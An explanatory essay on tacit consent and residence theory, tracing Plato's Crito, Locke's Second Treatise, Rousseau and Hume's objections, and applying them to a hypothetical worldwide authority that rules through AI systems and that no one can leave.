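# Tacit consent, residence and exit under AI rule that no one can leave

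## What is tacit consent, and when does silence count?

Tacit consent is consent given without words, by silence or by conduct such as staying somewhere. Political philosophers took up the idea because hardly anyone explicitly agrees to be governed. Most people grow up under a government and keep living in its territory. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that this counted as agreement. The view that adults consent to a state's authority by continuing to live in its territory is called residence theory, and its critics have mostly pointed out how hard it is to leave.

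Suppose one authority governs the whole world through AI systems that assess taxes, grant permits, settle disputes and direct the police. Ruth, who is thirty, has never voted for this authority, sworn loyalty to it or signed anything, and nobody has ever asked her to. She obeys most of its rules, and they would apply to her wherever she went. Has she consented to it?

Ruth's rulers could be a state, an alliance of states that had absorbed the rest, or a company whose systems every government had come to depend on. An AI system might also rule with no human in control of it. All of these are forms of *AI-mediated rule*, in which AI systems make, apply or enforce the decisions, whoever controls them, if anyone does. Ruth's situation is hypothetical, and nobody rules the world this way as of December 2026.

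### Power, authority and obligation

Ruth's rulers plainly have power, but political authority is a right to make and enforce rules for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a body has *de facto* authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it because enough of them, especially officials, believe, correctly or not, that it has this right.

Theorists disagree about what the right to rule includes. On the thinnest view, a ruler with authority merely does no wrong by issuing and enforcing rules. On a fuller view, the ruler can also place people under new moral duties, so that a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty to obey it. The American philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, finds the thin view inadequate. Zookeepers may have a right to control animals by force, but states also claim that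 their subjects owe them obedience. The difference would matter a good deal under AI-mediated rule. Enforcement might become so reliable that rulers no longer needed people to feel a duty to obey, and they could then control people much as a zoo controls animals, without having authority in the fuller sense.

Political obligation is a moral duty to obey the law of one's state because it is the law. Ruth's duty not to murder is not a political obligation, because she has it whether or not any law forbids murder. Simmons gives the example of a duty not to steal that comes from a promise to one's mother, which is not a political obligation either. Political obligation is usually understood as a duty that other moral reasons can outweigh, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007).

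Legitimacy is the moral standing of a power that rules rightfully, though people dispute what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts that the sociologist Max Weber used the word differently, for people's belief in their rulers' right to rule. Simmons objects that if favourable attitudes were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by misleading or indoctrinating its subjects. This objection is especially strong in Ruth's case, because an authority that ran the AI systems people use to learn about the world would have unusual means of producing those attitudes.

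### Consent as an act

Consent is an act by which a person gives another a right, or takes on an obligation, that did not exist before. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines it more narrowly as giving someone a special right to act where normally only you are free to act. You consent by expressing your intention to give that right, and you take on an obligation not to interfere. A man who lets a friend manage his money has consented in this sense. Consent differs from a promise in emphasis, because its main effect is to authorise someone else rather than to bind the person who gives it.

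Simmons holds that consent of any kind must be intentional and voluntary, so a person can consent insincerely but not by accident. He adds in *Forms and conditions* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that the person must know the important facts and be competent to decide. He also says that the content of some agreements, such as an agreement to become a slave, prevents them from being binding.

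People give express consent in words or by a recognised sign, such as a signature or an oath. Few ever have occasion to give it to a government, so theories that base government on consent have had to rely on tacit consent. Silence does not make this consent weaker. Simmons thinks that, in the right setting, saying nothing can express agreement just as well as shouting "aye".

### The board meeting

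Simmons gave an example of a setting in which silence counts as consent, first in a 1976 article and then in the book. At the end of a company's board meeting, the chairman announces that next week's meeting, which everyone must attend, will be on Tuesday at eight instead of on Thursday as usual. He asks, "Any objections?" and the members say nothing. They have tacitly consented, which gives the chairman a right to move the meeting and the members an obligation to attend on Tuesday.

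Their silence counts because five conditions hold:

1. The occasion is clear. Consent is obviously called for, and the person concerned is awake and knows it.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person who objects.

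Without a clear occasion, a known procedure and a known deadline, a member's silence might only mean that she misunderstood. The requirement that objecting be easy and safe covers the case where she understood but kept quiet because she had to.

Simmons illustrates this by varying the example. The chairman asks anyone who objects to show it by cutting off an arm at the elbow. Every member understands the question, the procedure and the deadline, and none objects. Nobody would take their silence for consent, because both the means of objecting and the consequences are outrageous. Either fault can occur alone. If custom required objectors to turn a perfect back handspring, only the means would be at fault. If they only had to raise a hand, but the chairman, who was also the local magistrate, always dismissed and jailed them, the fault would lie only in the consequences. Minor consequences don't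 invalidate consent, so a member who keeps quiet for fear of losing a lift to the station has still consented.

Simmons admits that none of these lines is sharp and that the condition about consequences is the most open to dispute. One could instead say that a frightened board member does consent, but that her consent does not bind her. He leaves this open because she has no obligation either way.

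A harder objection is that people often bind themselves to escape something terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority, drawing on the philosopher Harry Beran, gives two examples. People pay for health insurance because illness without it could be a disaster, and soldiers lay down their arms on condition that the enemy spares them. The insurance case does not really test Simmons's condition, because the insurer did not cause the illness and punishes nobody for declining. The surrender comes closer, because the side that receives the promise also makes the threat. If a surrender binds, a severe penalty for refusing does not always invalidate an agreement, and Simmons's condition needs some account of which threats do.

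By Simmons's conditions, Ruth has not tacitly consented, because nobody asked her anything that her silence could answer. This result does not depend on AI or, so far, on her being unable to leave. Simmons concludes on similar grounds that consent binds only a small minority of citizens in most modern states.

A worldwide authority could meet the communication conditions for tacit consent far more easily than any king did. It could use AI systems to send every adult a notice in a language they knew, answer questions about it, check that they had understood it and give them a deadline. Allowing for dissent would be harder. An objector would need an easy way to object that did not ruin her, but the authority would control her permits and the police, and she could not move away from it.

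It also matters who asks. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer altered the board meeting example so that a window washer swings in and proposes the new time. The board says nothing, but it has surely not agreed, because window washers have no authority to reschedule meetings. A ruler who calls for objections may likewise be assuming the very authority that the silence would have to supply. The encyclopedia entry answers that where nobody has authority yet, anyone may make a proposal. A merely *de facto* ruler could therefore ask, and could gain authority from people's silence, as long as they could object without fear. That seems right, but the condition is a demanding one, because Ruth's rulers, unlike the window washer, have complete power over the person they are asking.

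### Approval and near-consent

Simmons distinguishes two senses of "consent". In the attitudinal sense, to consent is to approve of something, as Ruth may be quite happy with her rulers. In what he calls the occurrence sense, to consent is to do something, at a particular time, that changes people's rights and obligations. Only consent in the occurrence sense bears on whether anyone has an obligation to obey.

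Terence Rajivan Edward points out in *Unintentional Consent* that someone who agrees to a meeting just to avoid being at odds with the majority has still agreed. Otherwise people could get out of any commitment by saying they had never liked it. Equally, a person who likes a proposal that nobody has put to her has not agreed to it. If polls showed that Ruth and everyone she knew approved of the authority, or if an AI system inferred this from their behaviour, that would be information about how they felt, but it would not be consent.

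Simmons describes acts that "imply" consent without being consent. Such an act may show that a person would have agreed if asked. It may make any later refusal senseless, as when a man explains at length that only an idiot would refuse to consent to the government. Or it may bind a person as if she had agreed. Someone who joins a baseball game, for example, may have to accept the umpire's rulings for reasons to do with the benefits of taking part, even if she never agreed to anything.

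Theorists have often taken such acts for genuine consent. The political theorist John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replies that the average voter has no intention of consenting to anything. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham had already mocked this loose talk of consent. After an English judge assured the public that all their laws had "the virtual consent of the whole kingdom", Bentham imagined the sultan Muley Ishmael congratulating the people of Morocco on the same good fortune, since he made all their laws as their virtual representative.

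Doctors can legitimately treat an unconscious accident victim based on what the patient would say if asked, and in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy Simmons accepts this as a genuine appeal to consent. He does not extend the point to what fully rational people would agree to, which shows at most that an arrangement is good. The doctors rely on a hypothetical answer because nobody can ask the patient. But anybody could ask Ruth, so an AI system that only predicted her answer would leave her out of the decision, even if its prediction were perfect.

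### Must the person mean it?

Simmons makes intention essential to consent. In a 1986 book, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defined consent by belief instead. Under his definition, which appears in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, any act or omission is consent if the person believes that it will change someone else's rights or duties, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that onlookers will understand it that way.

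Raz gives the example of a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. A visitor reads it and walks in to enjoy the afternoon. She does not intend to take on an obligation, so on Simmons's definition it is doubtful that she consents to the rules. On Raz's definition she does consent, provided she believes that walking in obliges her to keep the rules and that others will see it that way.

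Suppose Ruth's rulers put up a notice that anyone who goes on living under them after the end of the month accepts their authority. Ruth reads it and goes on living. On Simmons's account she has not consented, because she did not intend to accept their authority by going on living. On Raz's account it depends on what she believes. She has not consented if she thinks the notice has no effect because nobody can acquire authority over her by putting up notices, but she may have if she takes it at face value. Raz's definition of consent is therefore easier to meet, especially for people who believe such notices. It also doesn't mention threats, so it leaves open whether her choice was free.

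Edward is willing to give up the belief as well. In his version of the board meeting, one member is daydreaming when the chairman clearly makes the announcement and asks for objections. The chairman hears none. It would not be unusual for a colleague to tell the daydreamer afterwards that she had not objected and now had to come. Edward suggests that responsibility can replace intention here, because her inattention was her own doing.

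Simmons calls the idea of unintentional binding consent "a patent absurdity". His reason, in the case of governments, is that consent is an appealing basis for political obligation because it protects people from acquiring the obligation unknowingly or against their will. Edward's view is compatible with that protection, since unintentional silence might bind someone to attend a meeting without ever binding anyone to obey a government. So even if Edward is right about the daydreamer, a message that Ruth never opened need not put her under an obligation to her rulers.

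More recent writers have tried to do without the formal occasion. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption, rebuttable by evidence, that a person has actually consented. In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) drops the residence test and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. That definition fits Ruth's world better because it does not require her to have anywhere to go. But unless she could dissent safely, her lack of dissent might show only that she was afraid.

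The economist Albert Hirschman named two ways of responding to a power one objects to. *Exit* means leaving a state, organisation or service, or threatening to leave. *Voice* means trying to change it from within by complaint, vote, protest or bargaining. Ruth has no exit, so she could refuse only through voice.

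## Why did Locke think that staying is consenting?

The argument that people agree to obey a state by staying when they could leave is about two thousand years older than Locke. A well-known early version appears in Plato's dialogue *Crito*, set after an Athenian court has sentenced Socrates to death. His friend Crito urges him to escape from prison, and Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens questioning him about it.

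The Laws tell Socrates that he owes them obedience because they brought him into the world, they educated him, and he agreed to obey. Only the third reason depends on people being able to leave Athens. Once an Athenian has come of age and seen how the city is run, he may take his goods and move to a colony or another city if he dislikes what he sees. The Laws say that a man who knows how Athens is run and still stays has entered into "an implied contract" to do as they command. He may also try to convince them that a command is wrong, so in Hirschman's terms they offer him voice as well as exit.

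The Laws of Athens add that Socrates has accepted the agreement more plainly than anyone. He has hardly ever left the city, except for one trip to the games at the Isthmus and his military service, and he had his children there. At his trial he could have proposed banishment as his penalty, and the city would have let him go, but he said he preferred death. This refusal is the strongest evidence of his consent, because he had a definite chance to leave and turned it down aloud. His habit of staying at home shows only that he liked Athens, which is approval rather than consent.

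Simmons finds the Laws' argument much more plausible than Locke's, because Athens openly offered its people a choice and Locke's argument doesn't require a state to do so. Ruth's rulers could make the same proclamation, but it would give her no choice unless she had a colony or another city to go to.

### Why each generation has to consent

In the eighth chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke starts from the claim that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody comes under political power without consenting to it. People who agree to form a community also agree to let the majority decide for them. Otherwise illness, business and differences of opinion would stop the community from ever acting. But this agreement binds only the people who make it, so their descendants have to consent for themselves.

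According to Simmons, the classic consent theorists held that a government is legitimate only if it has authority over all its citizens, and that it gets this authority only from each citizen's consent. One person's refusal would therefore make the whole government illegitimate. Treating residence as consent solves this problem, since every resident then counts as consenting. But it also seems to make every government legitimate, including the worst, which Locke did not want.

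Locke comes to the subject of residence while answering the objection that nobody is ever free to start a new government, because everyone is born under an existing one. He replies in §113 that, if this were true, nobody could ever have founded a second lawful monarchy. Either all people are free, wherever they were born, or there is only "one lawful government in the world". Since people regard many governments as lawful, he can joke that his opponents need only point out which one it is, and all mankind will then easily agree to obey it.

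In §115 Locke observes that people have often withdrawn from the government they were born under and set up new ones elsewhere. Small commonwealths multiplied in this way "as long as there was room enough", until the stronger absorbed the weaker, and the large ones then broke up. Locke argues that if people had not been free to separate, there would have been a single universal monarchy from the start.

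Locke next argues, in §116, that a man must keep his own promises but cannot promise away the freedom of his son, who will be as free as his father when he grows up. He adds in §118 that governments behave as if this were true. Suppose an English couple have a child in France. The child is not automatically a subject of the English king, because he needs permission to be admitted to a subject's privileges. He is not a subject of the French king either, because his father may take him away and bring him up as he pleases. Locke concludes that a child is born a subject of no government. He is under his father's authority until he is old enough to judge for himself, and then he may choose which government to join.

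But hardly anyone remembers making such a choice. Locke explains in §117 that people consent one at a time, as each comes of age, so nobody notices and they suppose that they were subjects by nature. This could be right, but people would also notice nothing if nobody had consented. Locke therefore needs to identify some ordinary act that counts as consent.

### From owning land to using the highway

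In §119 Locke says that anyone who possesses or uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as they do so. This applies whether they hold land that will pass to their heirs for ever, lodge somewhere for a week, or simply travel freely on the highway. In effect, he says, being within the territory is enough.

Locke derives this from how land comes under a government. He argues in §120 that the founders of a commonwealth put their land under its jurisdiction when they joined, because it would be contradictory to join a society to protect their property and then exempt that property from its laws. Anyone who later buys or inherits the land, or uses it with permission, takes it on the same condition. Russell (1986), in *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent*, treats landownership as Locke's standard case and explains that Locke wanted to prevent people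 from seceding with their land. For example, an English landowner may move to France, but he cannot remove his farm in Kent from English jurisdiction.

Simmons offers a partial defence of Locke's seemingly absurd claim that walking along a road can create a duty to obey the law. He points out that the benefits of government come together, so a traveller who uses the road also enjoys the rule of law and the protection of the police and the army, as everyone in the territory does. Simmons thinks that accepting these benefits might create a duty of fairness or gratitude, and that Locke mistakenly called this consent. That would explain why Locke shows so little interest in whether the traveller means to agree to anything.

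The argument about land also assumes that the government acquired its territory rightfully. Locke's founders consented to put their own land under its jurisdiction. He says he is describing peaceful beginnings and will deal with conquest elsewhere. If Ruth's rulers had seized control of the world, nobody would have submitted the land to them in the way §120 describes, so people living on it would not be accepting a condition that its earlier owners had attached.

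### Why tacit consenters may leave

In Locke's theory, tacit consent comes from enjoying part of a government's territory and lasts only as long as that enjoyment. Under §121, a landowner who has given no other consent may sell his land or give it away, then join another commonwealth or agree with others to found a new one *in vacuis locis* (in empty places), wherever they find land "free and unpossessed". Someone who has expressly consented to be a member of a commonwealth may not leave to join or found another. He remains its subject for life, unless the government collapses or some public act ends his membership.

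Locke adds in §122 that people become members of a country only by express promise, not by obeying its laws and living quietly under their protection. Foreigners may spend their whole lives in a country, and have a duty in conscience to obey its government, without becoming members. He compares them to a guest who stays with a family for a while and has to follow its rules.

Russell argues that "express" here simply means in words, as it did for Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf, whose works Locke's readers knew. Locke doesn't make clear when people gave such consent. The historian John Dunn suggested that Locke was thinking of the oaths of allegiance that some people in seventeenth-century England had to take. If so, English people who had never sworn one had the same standing as resident foreigners. They had to obey the law but were free to emigrate. Russell accepts this result, while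 Dunn regarded native-born English people who stayed in England as members.

Locke is not consistent about who is free to leave. In §§116–117 he says that a son who inherits land must become a member of the society, which would require express consent and end his right to leave. In §§120–121 an heir, like any other new owner, consents tacitly and may later sell the land and leave. Russell recommends dropping the stricter requirement as a mistake, because tacit consent already prevents heirs from seceding with their land.

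The freedom to leave makes it easier to accept that an act as slight as taking a room for a week can count as consent, because a person can end the obligation by giving up the room and leaving the country. Express consent lasts for life, but people give it deliberately.

### What changes under a single government

Locke thus assumes that there are several governments, that some land is still unclaimed, and that people have a right to go to either. He knew that land could run out, since he says that new states multiplied only while there was enough room. But even when all the land was taken, a person could still move to another country. Hume later objected that a poor peasant has no real choice to leave his country. Under a single world government, still hypothetical as of December 2026, a rich person would have no such choice either.

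Some of Locke's argument would survive. If the world's states merged by treaty, their leaders' signatures would not make Ruth a subject, any more than a father's promise binds his son. But Locke would lose much of his evidence that people are born free. His example of the English child in France requires two kingdoms. His joke in §113 would no longer work either, because believers in natural subjection could point to the one government everyone was born under, though they would still have to show that it was lawful. Locke's best reply would be that nobody can give away another person's freedom, which doesn't depend on how many governments there are.

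If §119 is read literally, Ruth would be consenting wherever she went, and she could do nothing that counted as withholding her consent. Under §121 her obligation would last until she stopped enjoying the territory, which would happen only when she died. She would therefore be bound for as long as someone who had given express consent, although she had promised nothing. Yet she would have the standing of a foreigner rather than a member, and no country of her own to go back to.

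Ruth's staying doesn't show that she consents, because she would have stayed whether she accepted the government or not. Someone might defend Locke by saying that he requires only a *right* to leave, even if there is nowhere to go. He does say in §116 that people born under long-established governments are as free as people born in the woods, but this supports only the claim that Ruth was born free. Locke doesn't discuss a case like hers in these sections, but the freedom he describes in §121 is a freedom to join or found another commonwealth, and Ruth could do neither.

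### Does consent do any work in Locke's theory?

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin doubted that consent mattered much to Locke, even in a world of many states. In "Obligation and Consent" (1965) she asked why he put "all the stress on consent if it is to include everything we do". Her argument, which Simmons sets out and then rejects, is that if living in a territory always counts as consent, people who live under the worst tyranny consent to it. But Locke also holds that nobody can be bound to obey a tyranny.

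Pitkin's solution is that residents consent only to the terms of the founders' original contract, and so only to a government that keeps within its proper limits. She also thinks Locke regarded those terms as self-evident, so it hardly matters whether anyone ever agreed to them. On this reading, people's duty to obey a government depends on whether it keeps to those terms.

Simmons replies that consent can be necessary for an obligation without being sufficient. He imagines promising a friend two things: to help him commit a murder, and to give him half a year's income. Only the promise about the money binds, but it binds because he made it, not because giving money away is good. Similarly, Locke can hold that residents of every state consent, but that their consent binds them only when the government is good. Locke gives a reason for this limit in an earlier chapter, where he says that a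 man who has no power over his own life cannot give anyone absolute power over it.

This makes Locke consistent and fits his insistence on individual consent better than Pitkin's reading does. But if all residents consent automatically, their consent cannot explain why a good government may rule them and a bad one may not. It can explain why someone living in England must obey the English government and not an equally good one in France. Under a single world government, everyone would live in the same territory, so there would be nothing like this to explain. Even if Pitkin is wrong about Locke, then, in Ruth's world his theory would work almost as she describes. Ruth's duty to obey would depend entirely on how well her rulers governed.

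Simmons thinks that people can sometimes bind themselves to an unjust government, as long as they consent freely. An institution may be unjust to others without forcing anyone to agree to it. But even if Ruth's rulers were perfectly just, her staying would still not be a choice.

If tacit consent is only a rebuttable presumption, as Davis holds, then residence is only evidence that someone has consented. Its strength depends on whether people who don't consent tend to leave. Suppose an observer thinks a woman is equally likely to accept or not accept her government. If 90% of people who accept it stay, and 60% of those who don't accept it also stay, then learning that she has stayed should move the observer's odds from 1:1 to 3:2 in favor of her accepting it. If nobody can leave, both figures are 100% and the odds remain 1:1. The 90% and 60% are invented, but the result when nobody can leave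 doesn't depend on them.

Lawyers sometimes presume things for convenience, even when the evidence is weak. Ruth's rulers might likewise presume that she consents until she says otherwise. She could at least rebut that presumption, which Locke's traveller cannot do while he is still on the highway. But shifting the burden of proof onto her does not show that she ever agreed.

Davis also reads Locke's express consent differently from Russell. He thinks people give it chiefly by seeking to vote, not by swearing an oath or voting itself. This would make express consent much more common and, because Locke holds that it lasts for life, would make registering to vote a far more serious step than most people realise. Davis admits that Locke's theory, read this way, fails all four tests that philosophers commonly apply to theories of the duty to obey the law. He concludes that the tests are too strict,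 though a critic could equally conclude that the theory is inadequate.

### Rousseau's footnote

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), also says that residence is consent, but he wants the people to assemble at regular intervals and vote on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave its present officials in charge. He warns that a ruler who prevents such assemblies can exploit "a silence he does not allow to be broken" and claim the support of people who are too frightened to speak. People don't need somewhere else to go in order to vote on these questions, so a world government could hold such votes too.

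Rousseau adds that the assembled citizens may even dissolve the state. He argues this partly from a view he takes from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, that each citizen can already renounce membership by leaving the country. (He makes an exception for people who leave to avoid serving their country in an emergency, which he calls desertion.) It would be absurd, he says, if all the citizens together could not do what each can do alone. In Ruth's world no one could leave, so this comparison would no longer support that right. Rousseau would have to rely on his other argument, that people who made an agreement can end it if they all want to.

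In the second chapter of Book IV of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that the original social compact needs unanimous consent, so anyone who opposes it when it is made is left out of it and becomes a foreigner among citizens. Once the state exists, however, "residence constitutes consent". In a footnote, he restricts this to a free state. In other states, he says, "family, goods, lack of a refuge, necessity, or violence" may keep a man in the country against his will, and his living there then "no longer by itself implies his consent".

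Simmons groups Rousseau with Locke because neither requires the state to give its people a clear choice. But the footnote brings Rousseau closer to the Laws of Athens, who stressed that Socrates could have left with his property. The footnote also describes Ruth's situation almost exactly, since she stays because she has no refuge.

It is less clear what Rousseau means by a free state. He might mean one that people can leave, in which case no world government could qualify. He might instead mean one whose citizens govern themselves, which a democratic world republic could be. But its citizens would have no refuge either, so those who wanted to leave would be living there against their will. Rousseau's reason for not treating residence as consent would apply to them too.

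## What did Hume object?

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume described a peasant too poor to leave his country, fourteen years before Rousseau listed the things that can keep a man in a country against his will. The peasant example has become the standard reply to Locke, but it takes up only one paragraph of the essay. The surrounding paragraphs contain four other arguments against treating residence as consent, and most of them have nothing to do with poverty.

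Hume was writing about two British parties. The Tories traced government to God, which made resisting it close to sacrilege, while the Whigs traced it to a contract in which the people had tacitly kept a right to resist. Hume accepts part of the Whig story. Before there were fleets and armies, no man was strong enough to subdue a multitude, so the first governments must have needed their people's agreement. But he thinks this ancient agreement has no authority now, and that almost all governments on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the Revolution of 1688, which the Whigs admired, a majority of seven hundred people changed the succession for nearly ten million.

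A defender of consent can still say, as Locke did, that how a government was founded doesn't matter, because people who stay under a government they could leave have tacitly agreed to obey it. The five arguments are replies to this claim.

### People who think they have no choice

Pomona College's *Hume on Consent* (2024), a handout for a course in political philosophy, lists the two premises of Hume's opening argument. Staying can amount to consent only if a person thinks his allegiance depends on his choice. But people born under an established government think they owe it allegiance by birth. Hume says it would be absurd to infer a choice from the conduct of people who deny having one.

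The board meeting example supports the first premise. Suppose a member believes the company's rules already oblige her to come on Tuesday. When the chairman asks for objections, she says nothing because she thinks there is nothing to decide, so it is hard to call her silence agreement.

Hume supports the second premise by appealing to what people say and do. He observes that princes everywhere claim their subjects as property, and that the subjects suppose they were born owing obedience, much as they owe duty to their parents. In most countries, he says, a man who preached that political ties rest on consent would soon be imprisoned for sedition, unless his friends had already confined him as delirious. Hume finds only one passage in ancient literature that bases obedience on a promise, the speech of the Laws in Plato's *Crito*. Locke had explained that people don't notice themselves consenting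 because they come of age one at a time. Hume finds it strange that scarcely anyone remembers an act of mind that everyone supposedly performed as an adult.

On its own, this argument shows only that consent is missing where people believe that staying is not their choice, and that belief can change. Hume himself makes an exception for places where the Whigs' doctrines had been "carefully inculcated". A government could teach schoolchildren that staying is their own choice, and if they believed it, this argument would no longer show that their consent was missing, even if the government had closed the border.

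### The peasant and the ship

Hume next asks whether a poor peasant or artisan is really free to emigrate when he speaks only his own language, knows only local customs and earns barely enough to live from day to day. Hume says we might as well claim that a man freely accepts the rule of a ship's master by staying on board, even though others carried him aboard while he slept and he can leave only by jumping into the ocean and dying.

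This argument is about the cost of leaving. No law stops the peasant, but he can't pay for the journey or support himself when he arrives. He is like Simmons's board members, who could object only by cutting off an arm, and his staying is no better evidence of consent than their silence was.

On its own, the peasant example applies only to people who, like him, lack the money and the language to leave. A merchant with savings and good French is much freer to go, and a government could reduce the problem by paying for language lessons and the fare. The ship is a stronger example than the peasant it is meant to illustrate, because a rich passenger in mid-ocean is no more able to leave than a poor one, and neither did anything to get aboard.

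The Pomona College handout contrasts this argument with a passage Hume had published eight years earlier in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume argues there that a dangerously wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon owes the money, but a man who promises money to a robber does not. He holds that force is not essentially different from any other motive of hope or fear, so only public interest and convenience make one promise binding and the other not. If desperation doesn't cancel the wounded man's promise, it isn't obvious why poverty should cancel the peasant's consent.

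The most likely answer is that the wounded man made a promise, and the only doubt is whether it binds him. The peasant made no promise, so his critics have to infer one from his staying, which they can't do if he would have stayed anyway. On this reading, the ship example illustrates a lack of evidence of consent rather than an agreement invalidated by threats, and the two passages are compatible.

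### When the prince forbids people to leave

Some rulers have made leaving a crime. Under the emperor Tiberius, the Romans treated a knight as a criminal for trying to flee to the Parthians, and the ancient Muscovites prohibited all travel on pain of death. Hume thinks that a prince whose subjects had caught a "frenzy of migrating" would be right to restrain them, to stop his kingdom from emptying. He expects his readers to agree that the prince would not lose the allegiance of all his subjects by such a law, even though it plainly takes away their freedom to choose.

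Here even rich subjects cannot leave, because the prince forbids it. If they still owe him allegiance after he closes the border, their allegiance never came from their freedom to cross it.

The argument works only on readers who agree that these subjects are still bound. Rousseau, who counted residence as consent only in a free state, could answer that a prince who locks people in has lost any claim to their consent. Hume could reply with his view that general opinion is the only standard for settling moral questions, and that a theory must be wrong if it contradicts the practice of all nations and all ages. That view seems too strong, because it would make a widely shared mistake about authority impossible.

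### Settlers whose prince still claims them

Locke had said that people who dislike their government may found another in some empty place. Hume replies that people who sailed off to do so might imagine themselves free again, but their old prince would still treat them as his subjects.

These settlers could afford the voyage and nobody prevented it, but they didn't become free because the ruler they left could still reach them. A follower of Locke will say that claiming the settlers as subjects doesn't give the prince a right to them, and that he may simply be wronging them. That is a fair reply, and Hume again has only "the common ideas of mankind" to set against it. But whoever is in the right, his example shows that leaving frees people from a ruler only if the ruler can't follow them or chooses not to.

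### A quiet country under a usurper

In the last of these arguments, nobody tries to leave. A usurper banishes the lawful prince and rules for ten or twelve years. His troops are so well disciplined and his garrisons so well placed that nobody rebels or even complains, though the people detest him. Then the prince returns with an army raised abroad, and the people receive him with joy.

The people lived quietly under both men. If living under a ruler is tacit consent, Hume says, they consent to the prince no more now than they did to the usurper before. They behaved the same way whether they hated their ruler or welcomed him, so their staying isn't evidence of which one they accepted. The same was true in the earlier calculation, but the cause here is soldiers rather than distance or poverty.

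Their joy at the prince's return is some evidence of how they regard him, since nobody made them cheer. But Hume doesn't count it as the source of the prince's authority either. They welcome him because they think he is already their sovereign by birth, so the argument about belief applies here too.

Earlier in the essay, Hume explains how a usurper can control a people who outnumber his supporters a hundred to one. The usurper allows no open communication, so his enemies never learn how many they are. Even the men who carry out his orders may wish for his fall, but none of them knows what the others intend. A ruler whose AI systems read everyone's messages and picked out the discontented might get the same silence with far fewer soldiers, and the better a ruler is at silencing people, the weaker their silence is as evidence of consent.

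### The immigrant who knows the terms

Hume does not reject tacit consent altogether. He says the "truest" case is a foreigner who, before settling in a country, knows its prince, its government and the laws he will have to obey.

A foreigner who chooses to settle in a country faces none of the earlier obstacles. He correctly believes that the choice is his. He already had a country to live in, so he could have refused by simply staying there. Because most foreigners never move to the new country, his arrival distinguishes him from people who don't accept its government in a way that a native's staying does not. He also meets Simmons's conditions fairly well, although someone may not have told him that settling counts as agreeing.

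Hume then points out that princes expect less allegiance from an immigrant than from their natural-born subjects, although the immigrant's allegiance is more voluntary. If allegiance came from consent, a prince should rely on the immigrant most. The immigrant's old prince also still claims him. If he fights for his new country and his old prince captures him, the law of every country condemns him. He escapes punishment only because princes have agreed to spare such prisoners, for fear of reprisals.

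Hume calls the people's consent "surely the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but he objects that it has seldom existed in any degree and almost never in full. One reason is that human generations overlap, so people are born one by one under a constitution already in force. If one generation left all at once and the next replaced it, as with silkworms and butterflies, the new generation could choose its government together. Government therefore usually needs some other foundation, which Hume finds in society's need for order.

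### Rich and poor under one power

If Ruth had a neighbour who owned three aeroplanes and spoke nine languages, he would not share the peasant's troubles. He could pay any fare and manage in any city. But under a single worldwide power, which is still hypothetical as of December 2026, every city would be within the authority's reach, so he could no more leave than anyone else. Hume's ship somewhat exaggerated the peasant's position, but it describes Ruth's and her neighbour's almost literally, except that Hume's passenger could hope to reach a port.

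The settlers' case would also apply to both of them, since their rulers could claim them wherever they went. The usurper's case would apply too, unless they could complain safely. If an authority protected open dissent, the usurper's case would not apply to it, but the other two still would, because being free to speak would not give anyone a place to go.

A government that ruled everywhere would not need the emperor's ban, and it could truthfully say that it forbade nobody to leave. This should not help its claim to tacit consent. If a law against leaving takes away people's choice, having nowhere to go takes it away just as completely.

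The argument about belief is less secure. It applies to Ruth and her neighbour because both know that the matter isn't up to them. But rulers who controlled the schools and the AI systems that taught people about politics might persuade millions that they had chosen to be governed. Those people would meet Hume's condition about belief but still be unable to leave.

Hume's best case of tacit consent would disappear under an AI authority that no one can leave. There would be no foreigners to settle under it knowingly. Even its first subjects would not have moved there, because its rule would have reached them where they already lived.

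The Roman Empire is the closest example in Hume's essay of a power no one can leave, though even there a knight could try to flee to Parthia. Hume says that people "over the whole known world" were grateful to Augustus for an authority he had established by violence, but he doesn't treat their gratitude as the source of that authority.

### The peasant's position today

Official migration figures give a rough idea of how many people still resemble Hume's peasant. *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025), from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs, estimates that 304 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, were international migrants in 2024. Migrants are generally defined as people living outside their country of birth, though the estimates use citizenship where there is no record of birthplace. The share was 2.9% in 1990, and the Migration Policy Institute,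 a research group, puts it at 2.6% in 1960.

About 96% of people live in the country where they were born. This somewhat understates how many people leave, because it misses those who went abroad and came back. The remaining 4% overstates how many people resemble Hume's well-informed foreigner, because one migrant in six was a refugee, an asylum seeker or someone else displaced across a border, according to UN DESA. Their moving may be as little evidence of consent as the peasant's staying.

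Many people who stay in their country would rather leave. The polling company Gallup asks people whether, "ideally, if you had the opportunity", they would like to move permanently to another country. Ray and Pugliese report in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* that 15% of the world's adults said yes in 2025, or about 900 million people. That is roughly three times the number of migrants of all ages. The share was 33% in sub-Saharan Africa, but even in the European Union it was 21%.

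Gallup asks people only whether they want to move, leaving aside the difficulty of leaving that the peasant faces. Ray and Pugliese caution that wanting to move is not the same as intending to. It also doesn't necessarily mean rejecting one's government, since a person may simply want higher wages or to live near a sister. But the answers do show that for hundreds of millions of people, staying is not even a sign that they prefer to stay.

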